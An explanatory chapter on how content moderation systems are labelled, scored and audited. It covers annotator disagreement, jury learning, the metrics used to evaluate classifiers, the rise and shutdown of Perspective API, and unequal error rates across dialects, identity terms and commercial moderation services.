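Majority vote is the common choice. In *Web(er) of Hate*, 48 of the datasets used it, and another 27 brought in extra annotators to settle disagreements. A majority vote is simple and hard to manipulate, but it is unstable with few annotators. Most projects collect three to five labels per item, according to Aroyo and colleagues. If 42% of a large crowd would flag the pool post, a majority of three people drawn at random from that crowd will flag it 38% of the time. Whether the post is labeled a violation can then depend on who is drawn.

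This also makes the labels inconsistent, as Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements*. Two posts may contain the same phrase but get different labels because different people voted on them, even if every annotator was consistent. A model then has to learn from contradictory labels when nothing in the text explains the difference.

A team can avoid some of this by training the model on the share of annotators who flag a post. The model then learns that the pool post is contested, rather than that it is fine. But a share of 0.42 doesn't show that every Roma annotator objected, because any five objectors would produce the same number.

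Modelling each annotator separately preserves the disagreements that a majority vote discards. Davani and colleagues did this with 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. Their model had a shared part that processed the text and a separate output for each annotator, so it made 18 predictions per post and took the majority only at the end. Its F1 for predicting the annotators' majority vote was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority votes. Precision rose from about 50% to 59%, but recall fell from 69% to 60%, so a platform worried mainly about missed violations might prefer the model trained on majority votes. Results on a second dataset, about emotions, were mixed.

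The predicted disagreement also helped reveal errors, which may be a more useful result. Disagreement here is the share of people who flag a post multiplied by the share who don't, so its maximum is 0.25. It averaged 0.17 when the model got the majority judgment wrong and 0.05 when it got it right. The pool post would score 0.24, a strong reason to send it to a human reviewer.

Giving each annotator a separate model output works poorly for those who have labelled very little. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. This approach outperformed both majority voting and separate models for every annotator. The groups are based on labelling behaviour, so nobody has to decide in advance which demographic categories matter.

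In jury learning, the developer chooses whose opinions count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used 107,620 comments, each labelled by five of 17,280 annotators. Their model learned to predict an annotator's rating of a new comment from the comment's text, the annotator's earlier ratings and the groups the annotator belonged to. A developer then specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for instance six women and six men. The software draws 100 juries with that makeup, averages the predicted ratings within each and uses the median of those averages.

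On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the predictions for individuals were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version that used annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from modelling individuals, which fits the finding that individuals differ more than countries do.

The researchers also asked people who moderate communities on Discord and Reddit to design juries. The share of non-white members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the original annotator pool. The juries changed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, and changes were more common for comments that had divided the annotators. The study didn't test whether the new decisions were better, and there isn't an obvious way to do so without first deciding whose judgement to trust.

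In the twelve-annotator example, changing a single seat can reverse the verdict. The expected share of annotators flagging the pool post is 48% if four of the twelve are Roma and 55% if five are. The estimate of Roma opinion also rests on only three annotators. If one of them had passed the post, the expected share on the half-and-half panel would have been 44%, and that panel would have passed it.

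Gordon and colleagues acknowledge other risks. A developer could choose racist jurors, or a platform could blame the jury for its own decision. The jurors also never see the comment, since the software only predicts what they would say. These are serious objections, but most of them also apply to majority voting, where the annotators are in effect a jury that usually nobody chose deliberately. In the dataset Gordon and colleagues used, 74% of them were white.

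### Language models as annotators

Language models can label posts much faster and more cheaply than people, but their labels resemble some people's views more than others'. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini with labels that people of known demographics had given the same texts. It used three prompts and measured how often each model agreed with each human annotator.

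Within a task, all three models tended to agree with the same demographic groups, but those groups changed across datasets. The researchers suggest that the pattern may come from the task or from the people who happened to annotate it, rather than from a fixed bias in the models. The models tested are now old, so the particular groups may be out of date. The result is still a reason to avoid treating agreement between several language models as independent confirmation, or replacing a varied group of annotators with a varied group of models.

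One proposed remedy is to use a model in place of the missing annotators. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, built "community agents" from Wikipedia articles about six targeted groups. A moderating model could consult the relevant agent when it was uncertain how to classify a post. On 100 texts per group, average recall was 75%, compared with 42% to 59% for ordinary prompting methods. However, the test labels came from crowd workers, not specifically from members of the targeted groups. The improvement therefore shows closer agreement with crowd workers but does not establish whether the agents resemble the communities they represent.

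For *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 132 examples of insensitive speech from 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma minorities, who explained what was wrong with each. When GPT-4 comments on a new post, software retrieves relevant explanations and gives them to the model. In a trial with 15 people, opinions of the feedback's usefulness differed by ethnicity but not by religion. The collection is tiny by machine-learning standards, but it includes reasons, which labels leave out. Those reasons could help a model assess a post that doesn't resemble any of the examples on the surface.

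### Labels as the answer key

Developers usually keep some of the merged labels for testing. A model's accuracy is then how often it agrees with the people who produced those labels, under the guidelines they were given. For the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES, Aroyo and colleagues also collected verdicts from trust and safety experts. These differed from the crowd's majority verdict 34% of the time, and in most of these cases the experts called the conversation unsafe and the crowd didn't. A model that copied the experts perfectly would therefore score 66% if tested against the crowd's majority verdicts.

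The effect can be just as large for online comments. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on a toxicity classifier whose ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random violation above a random acceptable post, fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the researchers took account of annotators outside the majority. Existing moderation tools also did poorly on *ModelCitizens*, averaging 63.6% accuracy when Suvarna and colleagues treated the targeted groups' own judgments as correct.

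## How moderation systems are scored, and what Perspective API showed

A model can agree closely with its annotators on a test set and still do badly on a live site, where nearly every post is harmless. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 random Bluesky posts and judged 27 (2.7%) unsafe. Bluesky's labels cover pornography, gore and self-harm as well as rudeness, intolerance and threats. The best model in the study, Google's Gemini 3.5 with the platform's policy in its instructions, found 18 of the 27 unsafe posts and wrongly flagged about 15 of the other 973.

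### A million posts

Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 27,000 (2.7%) are violations and 973,000 are acceptable. With a recall of 0.67, the system catches about 18,100 violations and misses 8,900. If it also flags 1.5% of the acceptable posts, it makes about 14,600 wrongful flags. Its precision is then 18,100 ÷ (18,100 + 14,600), or about 55%, which means about 45% of the flagged posts broke no rule.

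Acceptable posts outnumber violations 36 to 1, so even a 1.5% error rate makes a large share of flags wrong. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the system could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of acceptable posts.

Accuracy does not show any of this. The table gives the same calculation for Bluesky's own moderation system, which had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12 on the random posts, and for a system that never flags anything.

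| System | Violations caught | Violations missed | Wrongful flags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 0.67, flags 1.5% of acceptable posts | 18,100 | 8,900 | 14,600 | 97.6% |
| Bluesky's system | 3,200 | 23,800 | 0 | 97.6% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 27,000 | 0 | 97.3% |

The two systems have the same accuracy, even though the first catches more than five times as many violations and makes thousands of mistakes that the second avoids. Their F1 scores differ, at 0.60 for the first and 0.22 for the second. But F1 weights precision and recall equally, and a platform may not want that.

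These figures rest on very few posts. Finding 18 violations out of 27 is compatible with a true recall of about 48% to 81%. Singh and colleagues, who also used 1,000 random posts, put the recall of Bluesky's system at 0.222 instead of 0.12, a difference of about three posts in a sample with 27 violations. The perfect precision also rests on few posts, because Bluesky had labelled only 0.6% of the random posts. When Singh and colleagues checked a sample of only posts that Bluesky had labelled, they agreed with 83.7% of its decisions.

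An evaluation therefore needs both a random sample of posts and a sample of flagged posts. The random sample contains too few flagged posts to measure precision well, and the flagged sample can't measure recall because it contains no missed violations.

With the same instructions, Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.88 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, where violations are common, and 0.55 on random posts.

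### Measuring the ranking

Precision and recall describe a system at one threshold. Since a company can move the threshold, researchers often measure how well a model's scores rank violations above acceptable posts.

A high score on one such measure, ROC AUC, can still leave many acceptable posts ranked above violations. At a score of 0.95, a violation in the million posts has, on average, 5% of the acceptable posts ranked above it. That is about 48,700 posts, more than the total of 27,000 violations.

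The precision-recall curve shows this problem more directly. It plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. The area under the curve, or average precision, is 1 if every violation scores higher than every acceptable post. For random scores, it roughly equals the prevalence, here 0.027.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to test publicly available hate speech detectors on 240,000 random tweets from 21 September 2022. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The detectors' average precision was 9.4%, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of test cases for known difficulties.

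Some of that drop occurs because academic datasets usually contain a larger share of hate, and average precision falls with prevalence even if a model ranks posts equally well. But the detectors also confused insults with hate speech. Among the 50 highest-scored tweets in each language or country, about a third were offensive without attacking a protected group. The academic datasets also contained relatively little political hate, which was common in most of the samples.

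The worse a detector ranks tweets, the more of them human reviewers have to read to find the hateful ones. With the best public detectors, moderators would have had to read at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English alone, to catch more than 80% of the hate. If they read only 1%, they would have caught 20% to 40% of it in most languages and countries. Platforms also have private models and user reports, so they may catch more hate for the same amount of reading.

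McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that average precision isn't generally superior to ROC AUC when violations are rare, despite its reputation. They also warn that average precision can unduly reward improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. A team that chose models by average precision alone might prefer one that improved in an abusive forum to one that improved in a quiet forum, where abuse is rarer but just as unwelcome.

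Both areas under the curve also include thresholds that no platform would use. Recall at 90% precision is closer to a real decision, because it measures the share of violations a system can catch if at most one flag in ten can be wrong. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at Meta, compared two ways of getting scores from the same model on one of the company's own moderation tasks. In the second, the model made an initial decision, answered specific questions about the evidence and then decided again. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.77 with the first method and 0.89 with the second, while recall at 90% precision rose from 0.05 to 0.59.

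If those recall figures held for the million posts, a platform that required 90% precision would catch 1,350 violations with the first method and about 15,900 with the second. Judged only by the areas under the curve, the first method would already look decent.

### What a score of 0.7 means

Ranking measures depend only on the order of the scores, not their values. If an engineer squared every score, the posts would stay in the same order and both areas would be unchanged. But a post's score of 0.80 would become 0.64, so a threshold of 0.7 would no longer catch it.

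A model's scores are calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that 70% of the posts scored 0.7 are violations. A manager who sets a calibrated model's threshold at 0.7 has chosen to act when a violation is at least 70% likely. Without calibration, the same threshold could mean acting on posts that are almost certainly violations or on posts that are unlikely to be. The parking comment's invented score of 0.72 is hard to interpret without checking how many other posts that scored about 0.72 were violations.

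Calibration also depends on where someone checks it. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half violations. There, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that the post is a violation. On the platform with a million posts, each violation has 36 acceptable posts beside it rather than one, so the odds become 7 to 108, or about 6%. For a post to be 70% likely to be a violation on that platform, it would have to score about 0.99. (This assumes that only the mix of posts has changed, and not the way people write.)

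Calibration is a problem for newer systems too. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured expected calibration error in models that screen chatbot conversations. To calculate it, researchers group predictions into bands by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of predictions. The lowest average error for any model was 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on chatbots' responses. The models tended to be overconfident, and several gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%.

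When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning usually contains the conclusion already, so the final verdict gets a probability near 0 or 1 even if another attempt at reasoning would have ended differently. Liu and colleagues at Meta describe this problem and address it by having the model reason about each post several times and averaging the probabilities. This raised recall at 90% precision by up to 0.05 on one task, with little benefit beyond four attempts.

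A model can get better at ranking posts while its probabilities and its decisions at a fixed threshold get worse. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models that return choices or probabilities directly instead of writing text. For each new Bluesky post, they gave one of the models, Laya, five similar posts with past decisions as a guide. Laya's ROC AUC, which measures ranking, rose from 0.658 to 0.723, but its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 50.5%. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, worsened from 0.313 to 0.447, compared with 0.25 for predicting 50% on every post.

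The other model, Jev, was better, but its accuracy at a given confidence level still varied with the data. At a confidence of at least 0.8, it was right 94.3% of the time on Bluesky posts and 74.9% of the time on a dataset of offensive and normal posts. Automating every decision at that threshold would therefore work well for the first set of posts but poorly for the second.

### How Perspective API became the standard

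Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017. High-profile harassment campaigns had made online abuse a public issue, and Germany passed a law that year requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. The service was free, returned a score in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. Publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

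Researchers also adopted Perspective API. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, identified 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 tested it as a baseline for detecting toxicity or hate speech, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 61 used it to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to filter language models' training text. The other 18 were critiques. These categories are approximate, because one reviewer sorted the papers by hand and a language model used as a check agreed on the type of use about 80% of the time.

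Hartmann and colleagues argue that much of this popularity came from Perspective already being widely used. Once it was part of well-known benchmarks, researchers who chose another tool could not compare their results with earlier work. Google's name also made the service more credible. Neither reason is evidence that the scores measured what researchers wanted to measure.

### What the scores measured

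Under Jigsaw's public definition, a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to drive someone away. But under their instructions, annotators could label a comment toxic if it met only one of these conditions.

An annotator who doesn't know the women may find the "happy birthday, you old dyke" message rude without expecting it to make anyone leave. The message would then be toxic under the annotators' instructions but not under the public definition. A model trained on those labels can learn them perfectly and still produce scores that don't match the definition on Jigsaw's website.

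The condition that a toxic comment is likely to make people leave a discussion is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds, and a study in which toxic conversations on Twitter drew more replies. Toxicity evidently drives some readers away and keeps others there, so a text has no single effect for a tool to measure.

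Perspective scored each text in isolation, as most classifiers of its time did. It also processed only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation. Abuse after that point would not have affected the score.

Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Even if the scores had been perfectly calibrated on that dataset, a score of 0.7 would have meant a 6% chance of toxicity on a platform where 2.7% of posts are toxic. Users easily mistook the score for a plain probability. In Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, the guide to a feature in a news comment system, the default threshold is "0.8 or 80%", and moderators see a "Toxic Probability Score" beside the comment.

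Jigsaw offered advice on thresholds, but researchers had validated those thresholds for particular collections of text. Hartmann and colleagues write that in practice each research team chose its own threshold, often without reporting it.

### What went wrong in use

Bryan Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The highest F1 they could get at any threshold was 0.33. This doesn't show that Perspective measured toxicity badly, because they were testing how well its scores identified incivility. But other researchers had already published findings about incivility among politicians based on Perspective's scores.

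Hartmann and colleagues found the same substitution in research on hate speech and on the safety of language models. Some researchers acknowledged that toxicity was only a stand-in for what they wanted to study, and others didn't mention it. Perspective also tended to miss hate that depends on background knowledge, and to flag people who quoted hate to oppose it.

The scores also differed between groups and languages for reasons that outsiders couldn't trace. For example, *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that German texts were scored as more toxic than texts in other languages, whatever their content.

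Changes over time were just as hard to trace, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Its creators had split each sentence in two, so that a model could continue the first half, and scored the halves with Perspective before September 2020.

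When Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same first halves again in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 the other way. They and Hartmann and colleagues both report a net fall of 49%, although the two published totals give 46%. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to about 5,200.

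New scores might be better than old ones, because slang changes and Jigsaw had known biases to correct. But users couldn't tell which version had produced a score, and Jigsaw said it couldn't announce every update. A team that retrained its own model to be less toxic and compared its new scores with ones from two years earlier could have seen an improvement even if the retraining had done nothing.

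Rankings changed too. HELM, a public benchmark that had tested 37 language models, kept each model's toxicity result from the time of its test. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs on a single date, 24 models changed position. One of OpenAI's models moved from 35th to 23rd, although its outputs were the same. The least toxic models mostly kept their places, so the old ranking was still of some use, but these changes appeared when HELM was only about six months old.

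### One tool at every stage

Researchers used Perspective at several stages of building and testing the same models, which made its errors harder to notice than those of a measuring tool that is checked against a different one.

Suppose Perspective scores the birthday message as toxic. A company that filters its training text with Perspective removes the message and thousands like it, so its language model is trained on fewer examples of how lesbians use the word among themselves. Another team trains a classifier using Perspective's scores as labels, and the classifier learns to flag the message. The team then tests it on a benchmark that Perspective also labelled, where the wrongful flag counts as correct and a better classifier would lose a point for not flagging the message.

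Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training text with Perspective. RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective to label its dataset, and later researchers used that dataset to test methods that had learned from Perspective's labels. Thresholds such as 0.7 turned uncalibrated scores into yes-or-no answers, which were then treated as correct.

Even a test against human labels can be circular, if the annotators followed the same instructions from Jigsaw that produced Perspective's training labels.

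How much damage this circularity did is less certain. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their account rests on the review and on qualitative evidence, and they haven't measured how much an error grows from one stage to the next. Their reasoning is still sound, and it applies to any retraining project. If a team rewards a model for lowering a tool's score and then reports that the score fell, it has shown that the training optimised the score. The team still has to ask people whether they find the results more respectful.

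### What can be said for it

Perspective often beat the alternatives. On the random tweets in *HateDay*, it outperformed the best open hate speech model in most of the languages, although its developers had built it to detect toxicity. The margin in English was small, with an average precision of 10.1% against 9%. In French it was large, at 37.7% against 16%. Tonneau and colleagues put this down to Jigsaw's effort to make the model work on unfamiliar, real-world text, which academic developers had mostly not attempted. (Tonneau is also one of the service's critics, as a co-author of the review.)

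Jigsaw was also more open than most companies that offer such tools. It published descriptions of its models, training data and an early evaluation in which the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and then ran a public competition to reduce that kind of bias. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's failures are unusually well documented because of this openness, and that the amount of criticism doesn't mean it is worse than tools nobody can inspect.

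Perspective API's website suggested modest uses: giving feedback to commenters, helping moderators review comments and letting readers filter what they see. In Coral Project's system, a commenter whose text scored above the threshold got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the second version also scored too high, it waited for a human moderator, who could publish it. A wrongful flag there caused the commenter some annoyance and a delay. Accuracy mattered far more when the same score was used to delete comments automatically or as evidence in a paper about the state of democracy.

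### After the shutdown

Jigsaw is closing Perspective API on 31 December 2026. It stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February and isn't offering direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI, less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and a change in its own mission.

Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to score new texts with it or rerun it to check old results. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues collected and saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The service has no public version numbers, so they recorded the time of each request. Researchers will be able to use the archive to compare new tools with Perspective as it was in those months, but not to recover the earlier versions used in years of published research.

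They also propose ten requirements for whatever replaces it.

| Requirement | What the successor's maintainers should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every release a version that people can cite, and record the model, data and metric behind each result |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Let users supply the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
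| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far people agree about a text |
| Multilinguality | Test each language separately and publish the results |
| Independence | Keep the tool open source, free of any one company and separate from the models it grades |
| Transparency | Open the model, its training data and its annotation scheme to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with the communities it affects, and keep a record of where they disagree |
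| Accountability | Have outsiders audit the tool continuously, and publish both their findings and the fixes |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the project by leaving |

Most of these would improve any measuring tool, but some conflict with each other. A tool needs personal data about speakers and their targets to take account of context, and openness about annotation means publishing facts about the annotators. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge both privacy problems. They also acknowledge that they haven't estimated the project's cost and that it has no lasting source of funding yet. Dynabench, a testing platform that began inside Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022, offers a precedent for an orderly handover.

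The requirement on uncertainty fits some uses better than others. A score that reflects agreement suits research into what people find disrespectful. A platform that enforces a written rule needs to know the probability that a post breaks the rule, which can be high even if many people dislike the rule. One number can't serve both purposes, so a successor would probably have to offer several instruments, as the review suggests.

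None of the existing alternatives meets all the listed requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. When Mazzoni and Failla tested five versions of it, the best had 81% accuracy on one collection of offensive tweets, but none reached 60% on another dataset.

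Like Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service is free and carries a similar risk. It has thirteen fixed categories, and developers can call it by a name that always points to the latest model, so the model they use may change.

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are guard models that anyone can download, and users can give them a written definition with each request. Hartmann and colleagues object that this lets whoever writes the instructions choose the definition, and that people track versions of their instructions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models. These objections concern people's habits more than the tools, because a research team can already save a fixed copy of an open model, publish its exact instructions and report how well the model's labels match human labels on a random sample when it uses them. The team would still have to show that the model follows the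 definition, and in tests by Majumdar and colleagues, Llama Guard had an F1 of only 0.14 on random Bluesky posts.

General-purpose models did better there, but they cost far more to run than a small classifier. Gemma 4, the strongest open model in those tests, processed about 49 posts with images a minute when given the full policy. At that speed, it would take roughly 7,000 copies running around the clock to handle the 500 million requests a day that Perspective once answered for free. Text alone is faster to process, and a newspaper's comment section needs a tiny fraction of that capacity. But a small publisher that relied on Perspective will now have to pay for computing or have its staff read more of the comments.

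## Unequal errors across dialects, identities, languages and viewpoints

The error rates so far have been averages over all posts, so they don't show differences between groups. If a system wrongly flags 1.5% of acceptable posts overall, a group that writes a tenth of the acceptable posts could have an error rate of 6% while everyone else's is 1%.

A "group" can mean the people who write posts, the people whom posts mention, or the speakers of a language. Researchers often don't know who wrote a post, so many tests use mentions instead. But errors on posts that mention a group can also affect writers outside it. A system that wrongly flags posts containing "gay" affects gay people who write about their lives, but also a priest who writes about blessing a gay couple and a reporter who covers the ceremony.

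### Measuring the gaps

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable posts that a system wrongly flags. Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, compared this rate across identity words. They traced the toxic score for "I am a gay man" to the training data, from which the model had learned to associate the word "gay" with toxicity. The word appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all training comments. If about a tenth of the training comments were toxic, as in the team's test set, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

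To summarise the gaps, the team added them up:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

Here FPR is the overall rate, FPRₜ is the rate for sentences containing the identity word t, and the sum covers all the identity words. If the overall rate is 2% and three identity words have rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, the sum is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 percentage points. The same formula works for the rate of missed violations.

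On 77,000 sentences built from templates, the gaps for the 51 identity words summed to 74.13 for the original model and 52.94 after the team added harmless examples to the training data. No gap can exceed 1, so the sum for a single model could be at most 51. The team trained each version ten times, so the totals presumably cover all ten copies, which would make the average gap about 0.15 before the change and 0.10 after it.

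A group with unusually few wrongful flags raises the sum as much as a group with unusually many, and a system that treats every group equally badly scores zero, the best possible result. The sum also depends on the threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed three versions of ROC AUC, which differ in where the random violation and the random acceptable post come from.

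| Measure | Violations come from | Acceptable posts come from | A low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Posts that mention the group | Posts that mention the group | The model confuses abuse of the group with ordinary talk about it |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Other posts | Posts that mention the group | Wrongful flags on posts about the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Posts that mention the group | Other posts | Missed abuse of the group |

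Perspective API's first toxicity model separated abusive from harmless template sentences containing "homosexual" almost perfectly, with a subgroup AUC of 0.98. But its background-positive, subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC was 0.43, which means it scored a harmless sentence containing the word as more toxic than an abusive sentence without it more often than not.

Jigsaw's public competition combined the results for nine identities with a power mean, which *HateXplain* (2020), a labelled collection of hateful and ordinary posts, also uses:

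M = ((1/N) × Σ mₛᵖ)^(1/p)

In this formula, mₛ is the AUC for group s and N is the number of groups. The competition set p to −5 (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019, *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*). A negative p gives extra weight to the groups with the lowest AUCs. If eight groups have an AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.91 but the power mean is 0.83, so a team can't make up for one neglected group by improving results for the others. In all ten models that Vaidya and colleagues compared on the competition's comments, the power mean of the subgroup AUCs was lower than the overall AUC.

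These AUCs don't measure errors at the threshold a platform actually uses. If a model scores every post about one group slightly too high, violations may still almost always score higher than acceptable posts, but a badly placed threshold could flag harmless posts only when they are about that group.

### Why the measures conflict

It would be natural to ask for equal precision, equal recall and equal wrongful-flag rates all at once. In general, no system can provide them if the groups differ in prevalence:

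FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × recall

Here p is the prevalence of violations in a group, and PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, in work on scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. It follows from counting posts. Caught violations make up recall × p of the group's posts. Multiplying that share by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share wrongly flagged, and dividing by 1 − p converts the result to a share of the acceptable posts.

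Suppose precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.7 in two groups that each write 100,000 posts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 2% | 4% |
| Violations caught | 1,400 of 2,000 | 2,800 of 4,000 |
| Wrongful flags | 933 | 1,867 |
| Acceptable posts | 98,000 | 96,000 |
| Wrongful-flag rate | 0.95% | 1.94% |

Someone in group B who never breaks a rule is twice as likely as such a person in group A to have any given post flagged. If the platform lowers group B's wrongful-flag rate to 0.95% and keeps precision at 60%, recall for that group falls to 34%. If it keeps recall at 70% instead, precision has to rise to 75%. The conflict disappears only if prevalence is equal in both groups, or if the system makes no wrongful flags or catches no violations.

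Arithmetic alone does not explain the gap. In group B the system reaches the same recall only at twice the wrongful-flag rate, so it is worse at telling violations from acceptable posts there. Equal precision hides this because violations make up a larger share of group B's posts, which raises precision.

### Which equality matters

Companies that remove comments have tended to compare how often they wrongly flag comments from different groups. Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) describes the aim as not removing safe comments from one group more often than from another. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) favors this comparison over calibration, which it describes as mathematically important but remote from what users experience.

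Equal precision matters more to moderators, who want a flag to be equally likely to be correct whoever wrote the post, while equal recall matters to the people who receive abuse. For a rule about respect, the best pair of goals is probably equal wrongful-flag rates among writers and equal recall among targets, because the people harmed are those whose acceptable posts are removed and those left exposed to abuse. Precision would then be unequal, which seems tolerable, at least where people check the flags. Raising group B's threshold can't achieve both goals on its own because it also lowers recall, so the model has to get better at judging group B's posts.

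The harm also depends on what the platform does with a flag. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a site that reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores. If its model scores comments containing "gay" too high, those comments are reviewed and published sooner, while other commenters wait longer.

All of this assumes that the labels are correct. In Jigsaw's data, Borkan and colleagues report that 28% of comments mentioning homosexuality were labeled toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Vaidya and colleagues report 19% for comments mentioning homosexuality from the same data. With equal precision and recall, the formula gives a wrongful-flag rate for these comments that is 4.6 times the overall rate using the 28% figure and 2.7 times using the 19% figure. Either figure could be too high, because the annotators may have mistaken some harmless comments about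 gay people for toxic ones.

Such mistakes could account for the entire difference in prevalence in the worked example. Suppose 2% of posts in both groups are true violations, but annotators mislabel about 2% of group B's acceptable posts as violations. Measured prevalence in group B is then roughly 4%. If a model flags 70% of the mislabelled posts, those flags are counted as correct. Its true wrongful-flag rate in group B is about 3.3%, but the rate measured against those labels would be 1.94%.

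### African American English

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled abusive or offensive in widely used collections of labelled tweets. Models trained on these tweets learned the association. On one collection, a classifier labelled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if the researchers first told them its likely dialect or its author's likely race.

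That experiment makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to what Black users write, since the tweets were the same and only the annotators' information changed. The classifiers are now outdated, but the mechanism still applies to any model trained on posts labeled in isolation.

### Commercial services

Small sites often use an outside moderation service instead of building their own. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries to five such services between March and August 2024. They used four collections of labelled text, balanced between hateful or toxic posts and acceptable ones. The rates of wrongful flags and missed violations, unlike precision, don't depend on that balance. The table gives those rates for two of the collections. Civil Comments contains mostly explicit abuse, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains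 more stereotypes and insinuation.

| Service | Civil Comments: wrongly flagged | Civil Comments: missed | SBIC: wrongly flagged | SBIC: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

All five missed more of the implicit hate. Perspective's low rate of wrongful flags on Civil Comments is less impressive than it looks, because annotators labelled those comments under the guidelines Perspective used.

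The differences between groups could be extreme. On a set of 200 toxic and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. Its recall was nearly perfect, but it also flagged at least 185 of the harmless statements, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling the two kinds apart.

To test whether identity words caused errors, the researchers changed only those words and compared the scores. They made about 26,000 pairs of sentences from templates and 9,000 from real posts. One version in each pair used a term for a marginalised group, and the other used a term for a dominant group. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts, enough to push a harmless post from 0.5 past a threshold of 0.7. The broader label LGBTQ+ added only 0.05. Terms for Latino people mostly scored lower than the corresponding terms for white people,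 so the scores were not biased against every minority.

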